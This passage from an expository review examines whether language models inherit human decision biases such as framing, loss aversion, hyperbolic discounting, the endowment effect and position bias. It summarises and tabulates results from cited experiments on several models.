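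|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk over gains but seeking it over losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging one choice in isolation from the rest | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greater impatience about waits that start now | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

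Claude 3 Opus was therefore mostly human-like on four of the six questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five. They did much better on the ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly every time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were mostly rational on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. None of the four ever committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

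Large recent models were 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer a preference question rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Bini and colleagues found a similar split in two financial tasks. When the models forecast the next value in a series from a chart, the larger ones were more accurate, while the smaller ones tended to expect the latest movement to persist, as people do. When the models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart, the larger ones were generally more influenced by how eye-catching the movements were, as people are.

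Despite their advantage in forecasting, the larger models showed the human bias when they forecast five steps ahead. They also showed it one step ahead when the prompt described the process that generated the series. That description made their forecasts worse, which did not happen with people.

However, a human-like response to a preference question is not always incoherent. The first row of the table uses the 1979 problem in which one group starts with an extra 1,000 and the other with an extra 2,000. The sure option and the gamble have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them and can choose either each time without violating an axiom. Bini and colleagues counted only the cautious option in both halves of the problem as rational, so even a model that consistently gambled would have been classed as "other". The preference for known odds raises the same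 difficulty here as in Tak and colleagues' experiment.

The third row is evidence against simple recall. Kahneman and Tversky reported that most people preferred a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a certain 5, but preferred losing 5 for certain to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. This result comes from the same famous article as the problem in the first row, yet none of the four models reproduced it even once. If the models had only been repeating published findings, they should have reproduced both.

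### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with instructions. Telling the model in one sentence to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational responses by about four percentage points on preference questions and three on belief questions. The increase on belief questions was only marginally significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by about four points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions.

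On the three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement over the single sentence. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational responses by 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to handle. Alternatively, describing human choices in the prompt may make the models more likely to produce them, even when instructed not to. That would fit a system trained to predict text, but we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

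In *CogBias* (2026), instructions to avoid bias also had mixed results. Averaged over three models, they raised accuracy on framing questions by 6.6 percentage points but lowered it by 21 points on questions about impatience. Instructions seem a poor substitute for removing the source of a bias, so it is important to know where in training the bias arises.

### Where in training the biases arise

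Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models are more human-like on preference questions partly because their developers rely more on human feedback. They think the improvement on belief questions comes partly from more data and computation. Their comparison cannot test these explanations, because all 12 models were trained with human feedback and the newer ones also differed in size, data and design. Their comparison of large and small models is also imperfect, since they count GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it scored higher on the general test of knowledge that they list.

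*Instructed to Bias*, an earlier paper by Itay Itzhak and others, gave the conjecture some support. It examined three biases after instruction tuning and human-feedback training and, according to Itzhak's later work, found them stronger in tuned models than in pretrained ones. But a bias that appears after tuning may already have been latent in the pretrained model.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come mainly from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. If the biases come mainly from the instructions, models tuned on the same set should have similar biases, and if they come mainly from pretraining, versions of the same pretrained model should have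 similar biases whichever set they received.

The results favoured pretraining. One measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

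Tuning still matters. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their developers' original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, where a negative score means the opposite of the human bias. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most versions kept the direction typical of their pretrained model. So tuning brought the bias out, but its direction depended largely on something in the pretrained model.

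A silhouette score of 0.104 is also low, so the pretrained model accounts for only a modest part of the differences in bias. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that this effect comes from human text alone. The experiment also didn't include training from human feedback, the stage that Bini and colleagues' conjecture is about.

Christian and colleagues come closer to that stage. They studied ten reward models that developers had built from either Llama or Gemma, two families of pretrained models. One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same human preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variations of "freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favored variations of "love". Christian and colleagues traced the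 difference to the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models.

The preference for freedom over love shows that human ratings don't overwrite what a network learned earlier, even in the network used only to predict those ratings. It isn't itself an inherited failure, because it breaks no axiom. Together with the swapping experiment, this finding suggests that pretraining is more likely than human feedback to be the main source of inherited biases, with raters strengthening or weakening them. An experiment that varied only the amount of human feedback could settle which is the main source.

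### The same answer for a different reason

A model can copy a human answer without sharing the process that led people to it. Changing the question often reveals the difference. If a person turns down a gamble because she fears the loss, a smaller loss should make her more willing to accept. A system that has only learned the usual answer to a familiar question may respond to the smaller loss differently, or not at all.

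People will pay only a little to play Bernoulli's coin-tossing game, despite its infinite expected value. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At the more random of two settings, 26 of them named a finite amount and the median was $10, so their answers look like human ones.

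Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which they calculate gives it an expected value of $21. The shorter game can never pay more than the original and sometimes pays less, so a person who would pay $10 for the original should pay $10 or less for the shorter one. But 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value for the shorter game. At least 11 of them must have bid $10 or less for the original and about $21 for the shorter game, which is worse. This inconsistency is more basic than any in Allais's problem, because it violates the rule that a better chance of more money is worth at least as much.

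The original bids may not have been copies. A model that normally pays the expected value can't pay an infinite amount, so it has to choose another number, and $10 is the sort of number people choose. Under either explanation, the models' caution in the first game didn't predict what they would do in the second.

Cues to be more human changed the models' bids more easily than they changed how the bids varied with the game and the player. Huang and colleagues varied the number of tosses, the number of plays, and the player's wealth and occupation, and classified each model's response to each change. When the prompt began by asking the model to imagine being human, the number of human-like responses rose from 13 to 27 out of 112. Instruction tuning lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons, but the response to a change stayed in the same category in 30 of 42 comparisons. These counts are less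 certain than the bids themselves, because Huang and colleagues relied on earlier research to decide what counted as human-like and did not put the same questions to people.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, varied the story around a gamble and kept the numbers the same. Five models chose between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, all of which are worth half a point on average. Payne presented these choices as gains or as avoided losses in stories about business, careers, sport and international crises. The size and even the direction of the framing effect depended on the story:

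| Story | Choice | When facing a loss | When facing a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | riskiest option | 86% | 1% |
| Border dispute | middle option | 75% | 33% |
| Company merger | safe option | 66% | 62% |
| Career change | safe option | 87% | 42% |

In the career story, all five models took more risk when facing a gain, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. Payne thinks the models absorbed attitudes to risk from the way people write about each subject. If they had only memorised the rule that people gamble when they are losing, he argues, they would have applied it everywhere.

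The largest effect is the weakest evidence for this, because the two versions of the championship story are not really the same choice. A certain half-point lead may win the title when the game is tied with two minutes left, so a coach who cares only about winning should take it, but half a point is useless to a team that is 15 points behind. The crisis stories also involve allies and the use of military force, which the points leave out. In one response, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated that all three options in a crisis had the same expected value and then chose among them on strategic grounds, which is not clearly a mistake.

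Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in purely mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. Both models reported indifference almost every time, whether the starting point was below zero or at zero. But indifference was the correct answer, because the prompt had defined the value of a result as equal to its size and asked for the option with the highest expected value. When Payne made the models pick one option, they took the certain half point in all 399 valid trials. This is better evidence that wording matters, because the frame could have affected the choice between tied options, as it often had in the stories, and it made no difference here.

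An inherited bias is therefore hard to predict from human psychology. If we know whether people prefer a sure gain because of loss aversion or because of noisy impressions, we can better predict what they will do when the stakes or the odds change. If a model has picked up only the preference and not its cause, that knowledge may not help us predict its next choice.

### A tidied version of human choice

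The human behaviour in the text may be unrepresentative. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 of the problems from Peterson's large collection. When GPT-4o worked through each problem before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, but 0.48 with people's actual choices. GPT-4o gave similarly rational answers when asked to simulate a person making the choice.

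One suggested explanation is that authors and editors remove mistakes from books, articles and blog posts before publishing them, so the text contains fewer bad decisions than real life. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, and what they write about each other may reflect this. When GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those made by people.

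A simpler explanation for the prediction result is that once a model starts to write out its working, it may just solve the problem and give the solution as its prediction. Without written working, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities, so the models may not hold a fixed picture of people as rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

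Human text includes examples of people making common mistakes, but also textbook solutions and advice on avoiding those mistakes. The prompt affects which of these a model draws on, so a model trained on human text does not simply reproduce the average person's behaviour. This may be why models of the same generation looked almost perfectly rational in Liu and colleagues' experiment and mostly human-like on Bini and colleagues' preference questions.

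### Reasoning models and training on outcomes

The models in Bini and colleagues' study were also at a disadvantage because the prompt's template put the choice before a brief explanation, so a model that followed it had to choose before writing out any calculation. None of the 12 was a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found that later reasoning models choose between simple gambles much as an expected-value maximiser would, and Tak and colleagues' models satisfied the axioms more often with their thinking switched on.

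Reasoning models also differ in their training. Much of the additional training uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so a response receives its reward for being correct, whether or not a rater would like it. According to the tuning formula, this should reduce an inherited bias when the biased answer gets a lower reward than the right one. Suppose the untuned model makes a typical human mistake 80% of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the mistake, and β is 5, the tuned model is right 97% of the time. But if both answers get the same reward, the tuned model still makes the mistake 80% of the time.

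Training on outcomes should remove inherited biases only where they reduce reward. Mistakes about probability should disappear early, because they lead to wrong answers. A habit of preferring known odds to unknown ones when the options are otherwise equal could last indefinitely. Training a model to write programs that pass their tests does not directly teach it to treat a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate as equivalent when it advises a patient.

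The results in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) fit this prediction. Kraishan tested seven models on 30 management decisions designed to trigger six biases. The decisions required judgement and had no calculable answer, and each came in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature added. The reasoning models were no less biased than their conversational counterparts, and more thinking did not reliably reduce the bias. The two reasoning models in Payne's study were also as susceptible to framing as the others.

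But Kraishan's experiment was a weak test of long deliberation. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens (pieces of words) whatever limit he set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620 even when it could use 8,192. The study also included only five decisions for each bias, so it could have missed moderate improvements.

Of the six biases, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, ran in the same direction as in people. Framing reliably had the opposite of its effect on people. Kraishan does not establish why, but straightforward imitation can't explain it. Human writing also contains plenty of warnings about framing effects, so the models may have overcorrected. Asking a model to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but with so few decisions, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

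The formula describes an ideal, and real training also changes behaviour on problems it never rewarded. Ge and colleagues found evidence that mathematical training makes the main difference, which suggests that this happens with gambles. A model that has learned to calculate in one setting may calculate in any setting that looks similar, which would remove more inherited biases than the formula implies. It is unclear how far this extends beyond numerical problems, and Kraishan's results are not encouraging.

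Developers will still need raters for advice, writing and other work that a computer can't check. Some already use models as judges, but research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that these judges are biased toward longer answers and toward text that they can easily predict.

Training on outcomes can also remove habits worth keeping. If the reward is an average score, an agent that turns down a favourable but risky bet loses reward, so training pushes it towards maximising expected value. An inherited reluctance to risk everything at once would count as a bias under that reward, even if the agent's owner wanted the agent to be cautious in this way.

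## Failures caused by human bodies, emotions and lifespans

Psychologists and economists have blamed people's bad decisions on hunger, tiredness, fear and the knowledge that they will die. None of these seems to apply to a computer program, so an AI system should lack the resulting failures if these really are the causes. Impatience is a good test case because theorists have worked out the mathematics of several rival explanations for it.

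### Impatience that reverses

Economists usually describe impatience with exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. A reward r that arrives in t days is worth

V = r·γ^t

today, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. People and many animals fit a hyperbolic curve better:

V = r / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means greater impatience. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, illustrate the difference with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million. If the stranger instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 reproduces both choices:

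| Days until the $1 million | Value today of the $1 million | Value today of $1.1 million one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $916,667 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 30 | $142,857 | $152,778 |
| 365 | $13,514 | $14,825 |

An exponential discounter either waits in both cases or in neither, because waiting one more day for the larger sum multiplies its value to her by 1.1γ whenever that day comes.

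The hyperbolic discounter may also change her mind. A year ahead, she plans to wait for the $1.1 million, but once the $1 million is less than five days away, she prefers to take it. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, many researchers have used such reversals to explain why people give up long-term plans for immediate rewards. On any single day she can rank all the payments consistently, so she doesn't violate the four axioms, but her rankings on different days conflict.

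### A cause that needs no body

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that an agent with no dislike of waiting could have the same hyperbolic curve if it was unsure how risky waiting was, so the reversal may not come from temptation.

Suppose half of all such strangers are reliable, and each of the others has a 20% chance per day of withdrawing the offer for good. Tomorrow's $1.1 million then has a 90% chance of arriving. Its expected value is $990,000, so an expected-value maximiser takes the $1 million now. If the choice is instead between $1 million on day 365 and $1.1 million on day 366, the same agent prefers to wait for the extra $100,000. Nearly all the unreliable strangers will have withdrawn by day 365, so the chance of payment is about 50% on both days and the extra day adds almost no risk.

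Sozou's own version uses a continuous range of risks. The hazard rate λ is the risk per unit of time that the reward will be lost. If the agent knows λ and it is constant, the chance that the reward survives until time t is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). An agent that doesn't know λ has to average over the possible values. If it considers high rates less likely than low ones, with probability density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), the average is

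∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, and k is the average hazard rate. The hazard doesn't have to be death. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal whose food store may be raided and a lender whose debtor may default. An AI agent that lends money faces the second risk as much as a person does.

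Sozou's result doesn't explain every reversal, however. If the offer still stands after 360 days, the stranger is almost certainly reliable, so the agent should stick to its plan and wait. An agent that has seen an offer survive for s days should replace k with k/(1 + ks), which lowers k from 0.2 to about 0.003 after a year. So something else must explain why someone abandons her plan in the last five days. It could be temptation, or uncertainty about when rewards will arrive, which Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 2005 can also cause reversals.

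### Death, poverty and dread

Human lifespans explain little of human impatience. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reports that discount rates measured in people and animals are 10 to 100 times higher than the risk of dying would predict. At 65, for example, the yearly risk of death is roughly 1% to 1.6%, which would justify asking for only about $1 to $1.60 extra to wait a year for $100.

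Other circumstances, such as a tight budget, seem to matter more. A person with $1,050 who needs $1,000 for food and rent can save at most $50, however good the interest rate. She would score as extremely impatient on standard tests, even if she cares about next year as much as anyone. An AI system managing her money should usually make the same choices, so they shouldn't be counted as a human failure that the system ought to lack.

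Dread is a better example of a cause that depends on emotion. Many people would choose a larger electric shock now over a smaller one later, just to get it over with. Tannira and Bettencourt model dread as a cost that builds up during the wait. Suppose the present value of a $100 loss shrinks by 5% a year, but dread costs the person facing it $7.50 a year. Postponing the loss for a year then costs her about $102 in total, so she should take it immediately. An agent that feels no dread would postpone the loss, unless it was acting for someone who does.

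### Time preference in trained systems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers usually discount later rewards exponentially, partly because this guarantees that some standard learning methods settle on an answer. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. Fedus and colleagues note that this is equivalent to not discounting but having a 1% chance of dying at every step.

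They then built a program that discounted hyperbolically, by learning values at many exponential rates and averaging them. In a simple test, the program chose between paths, and longer paths gave larger rewards but exposed it for longer to a risk of unknown size. It estimated the paths' values far more accurately than programs with a single exponential rate. It also beat a strong existing program on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned at many rates and then chose its actions using a single exponential rate did about as well, so the improvement came from learning over several timescales, and choosing hyperbolically had no clear further benefit.

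The discount rate used in training need not match the advice a language model gives about money, so researchers have to measure that separately. *EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum later. These are the annual interest rates that best fit four models' choices:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
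| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every column, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus come close. Gemini's rate falls with delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's would. In one answer, Gemini chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its reasons included the risk that the payer would default, which is Sozou's kind of explanation, and the trouble of keeping track of a future payment. That trouble could produce most of the pattern by itself. A constant rate of 9%, plus a one-off charge of $1.30 for any delay, would look like rates of about 24%, 11%, 10% and 9%. We therefore can't identify the cause of a discount curve from its shape.

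*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) also found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The nearly flat rates of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus suggest that this trend doesn't extend to all newer models, though the two tests used different sums and delays.

Language models seem to be more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to people. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient, so extra computation doesn't have a consistent effect here.

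Some small models barely have a measurable time preference. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer delays, which fits neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting. Qwen3-8B showed a sensible pattern, but most of the other models did not.

Imitation of people could explain some of the impatience that does appear. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model answered a series of questions about whether it would prefer a smaller sum now or 20 cents in four weeks. When asked to explain, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated an answer from the discount rates people commonly show. The model may not have produced its answer this way, but the explanation fits what we would expect from a system trained on human text.

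### Hunger and fear without a body

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money six language models would accept for various inconveniences to users. Five of them put a higher price on waiting an hour for a food delivery than on waiting an hour for an appointment, as if they were allowing for hunger. Users get hungry even though models don't, so an assistant that ignored hunger would give worse advice. The models' answers varied much more for pain. For a stimulus at half the level a person could tolerate, four models began to accept payment at €1 to €5, GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral refused.

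Fear is easier to study because experimenters can try to induce it. In people, fear tends to lead to safer choices and anger to riskier ones, although the effects vary between tasks. Tak and colleagues tried to produce these effects in language models in two ways. One was to instruct a model to pretend to feel an emotion. The other was to change the model's internal activations without changing its instructions. They used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction in the activations associated with, for example, fear, and pushed the activations in that direction while the model ran.

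Qwen3-4B normally chose between a gamble and a certain sum by expected value. It stopped gambling almost entirely when told to act out fear, even mild fear, and accepted some gambles worth less than the certain sum when told to act out anger. Steering its activations towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more when the gamble was better, which is closer to how people behave. The effects of steering were smaller and less reliable than those of instructions, and they differed between models.

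Refusing every gamble is less extreme than it sounds, because the best ones in this test were worth only 15% more than the certain sum. Someone with the utility curve x^0.68, which fits how Tversky and Kahneman's students valued an even chance of $100, would have refused them all too. The model's response to bets with possible losses was more unusual, because prompted fear made it reject every one, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. The students typically wanted about $2 of possible gain for each $1 of possible loss, so most would probably have accepted that bet.

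The models' written reasoning suggests why the two methods had different effects. With the instruction, Qwen3-8B wrote about what a frightened person would choose and then gave that answer. With strong steering of its activations, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was itself shaking and repeatedly lost track of the question, so confusion may explain part of the change in its choices. Both methods also made Qwen3-4B slightly less consistent with the axioms.

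These experiments show that a model's internal representation of an emotion can affect its decisions as well as its tone. They don't show that the model feels the emotion. They also don't show that fear would arise by itself in a model facing a threat, because the experimenters supplied it each time. Even so, anyone who can insert an instruction to act frightened into an agent's prompt may be able to change how much risk the agent takes.

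Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested whether the feelings models report are connected to their choices. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine tuned models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. In two models they studied more closely, rating many outcomes together made the ratings almost proportional to the money.

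When the models chose between gambles and certain sums, the stronger response to gains largely disappeared. The two models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. If something like an emotion were driving these choices, and the ratings measured it, the ratings should have improved the predictions. Marks and Vollberg say that the ratings are not evidence of feelings.

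### Attachment to possessions

People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, a pattern called the endowment effect. One common explanation is loss aversion, since the seller counts giving up the object as a loss while the buyer counts getting it as a gain. Emotion may also contribute. In studies, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, often by enough to reverse the usual gap.

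Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell everyday objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price at which they would buy them. All the models they tested showed a reversed endowment effect. Without emotional steering, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89.

One possible reason is that the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted. To test this, the researchers described the object as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The average selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when they said that the owner wanted to get rid of it. Both were well below the buying price, so the explanation can't account for the whole gap. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set a fair price instead of a profitable one.

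In trading, the reversed effect would be worse than the human one. A person who asks too much for her mug misses some good deals, but an agent that bought at $7.89 and sold at $5.17 would lose $2.72 each time. It is less clear whether a model would make these trades, since the one in the experiment only stated prices.

### Which failures should disappear

Fatigue is the human failure we can most confidently rule out in AI. A program can make its thousandth decision of the day with exactly the same computation as its first, provided that its prompt doesn't include a record of the previous 999.

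We can be fairly confident that today's language models don't feel hunger, but much less confident that they will never choose as a hungry person would, because they learned from people's writing. The same is true of dread, which can lead people to get unpleasant things over with quickly. A model that had only copied this habit might hurry to get a dental appointment over with, yet postpone an unpleasant event that people seldom write about.

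Fear should not disturb a reasoning model's choices between simple gambles unless something in its prompt or activations introduces it. This prediction probably holds for the models Tak and colleagues tested, but those were mostly small, and an agent in ordinary use reads a lot of emotional text, which could introduce fear.

The endowment effect already seems to be missing, though the evidence consists of hypothetical prices from a few open models. It could also return for a different reason, because an agent trained to bargain for its owner may learn to ask high prices and offer low ones, and so appear attached to its possessions when it is only negotiating.

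AI agents will probably still be impatient, because they too will be unsure whether other people will keep their promises. But if temptation is what makes people change their minds as a reward gets close, AI agents probably won't do the same. Confidence in this prediction should be low for now, since the measurements above compare different delays without following a model's plan over time. A better test would have an agent commit to waiting, then offer it the smaller sum again as the payment date approaches.

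## Inconsistencies that AI systems have and people mostly lack

A list of human failures is an incomplete guide to AI, because language models have failures of their own. A model may change its choice when two options swap places, when their labels change from numbers to letters, or when the question is worded slightly differently. It may also give different answers to the same prompt, because most systems pick each word partly at random. People can be inconsistent in these ways too, but in the few experiments that asked both the same questions, many models' answers changed more easily.

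Some of these inconsistencies are noise on top of a stable preference, and averaging removes them, but others suggest that there is no stable preference.

### How a model picks a letter

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and made them answer with a single letter. None of the models reasoned before answering. A typical pair was

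- A: an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%
- B: an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%

where the standard deviation measures how much the return varies.

Before a language model writes anything, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The probability that it writes token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ exp(u_j/τ)

where u_i is the token's score, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. This is the softmax formula. If B's score is 1 higher than A's and no other token has a real chance, the model picks B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Close to zero, it always picks B.

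Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people whose choices are partly random. In their random-utility model, a person chooses the option with the highest u_i + τ·ε_i, where ε_i is random noise with a Gumbel distribution. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. Economists have to infer a person's u from many choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. But the equivalence holds whatever the scores are, so it doesn't show that a model would give a portfolio the same score in a different question.

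To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β·(σ² + μ²)

and that the gap between two scores is κ times the gap between the two values. A higher β means more aversion to risk, and a higher κ means more decisive choices. For Qwen 3 14B, β was 0.0033 and κ was 0.63. That puts A at 4.6 and B at 10.2, so B's score is about 3.5 higher and the model should choose B 97% of the time.

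### Which option comes first

The models did well on the content of the choices. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it every time. Rankings of three portfolios were transitive in over 95% of tests for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%.

These results are corrected for the order of the portfolios, though. Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios' positions, and combined the two answers so that any preference for a position cancelled out. For Qwen 3 14B, coming first raised a portfolio's score by 1.38 points on average. This matters little in the example, where the model should choose B 99% of the time when B comes first and 90% when it comes second. But if B's return were 8% instead of 12%, the figures would be 93% and 45%, and the order would decide which portfolio the model favours.

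This bias also appears between portfolios that differ, although Buchanan and Foster write that it appears only between identical ones and so has no economic consequence. In their own robustness checks, they counted how often seven open models picked the same position in both orders, meaning that position settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standard. The 42% is fairly harmless, since a chooser loses nothing by settling a tie arbitrarily, but the 14% includes real decisions about how much risk to take.

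When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before choosing, the bias toward a position grew in all four and also changed direction in one. But the models in Ge and colleagues' study, which were trained to reason rather than just prompted to explain themselves, hardly ever changed their choice when the order of the options changed.

The evidence on whether labels affect models' answers is mixed. Replacing A and B with random tokens made no meaningful difference to the portfolio choices. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about them could not be upheld.

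### A third option that nobody should want

Experimenters usually produce the decoy effect in people by adding an option that is worse in every respect than one of the original two but not the other. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) used this kind of decoy with language models. A decoy that is worse than both originals has little effect on people, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models choosing between job candidates showed the same pattern of bias as people.

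Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the original two. It should have had little effect, but it often greatly changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold. It ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change. Even a change that large may not alter which portfolio a model favours, since a model whose odds go from 300 to 1 down to 20 to 1 will still nearly always choose the same one. Models that strongly favoured one position also tended to score low on this index, and Buchanan and Foster suspect that the two problems are related.

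The index can mislead because it penalises models for being decisive. A model that gave every portfolio nearly the same score would do very well, as it would have no preference that a third option could disturb. Llama 3.1 8B is close to this. An extra point of risk-adjusted return multiplies its odds of choosing a portfolio by only 1.04, compared with 4.4 for Gemma 4. In a separate experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of one model to have the same attitude to risk but different levels of decisiveness. The index fell from 0.95 for the least decisive version to 0.50 for the most decisive.

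### The price of risk in three wordings

All twelve models were averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. This breaks no axiom, but an owner might care about the differences between models, and even more about whether one model's attitude to risk depends on how she phrases the question.

Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings on the open models, a compact list and a neutral rephrasing. Suppose a model can have a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%. The fitted curves imply that it would need at least these returns to accept a standard deviation of 20% instead:

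| Model | Main wording | Compact list | Neutral rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5.0% | 6.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B requires about three extra points of return for the added risk with the main wording, but almost none with the compact list. These estimates already correct for position, so asking in both orders would not remove the difference. Gemma 4 scored far worse on the added option and always chose the same position when the two portfolios were identical, but the extra return it requires for risk is nearly the same in every wording. It therefore seems to have a stable preference that is easy to disturb near a tie. It is doubtful that Llama 3.1 8B has a stable attitude to risk at all.

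### One vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect of wording. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, but people who choose B die unless about half of all people choose B. One version of the question began by stating that anyone who chose A would survive. The other described what would happen to everyone if a majority chose A or a majority chose B.

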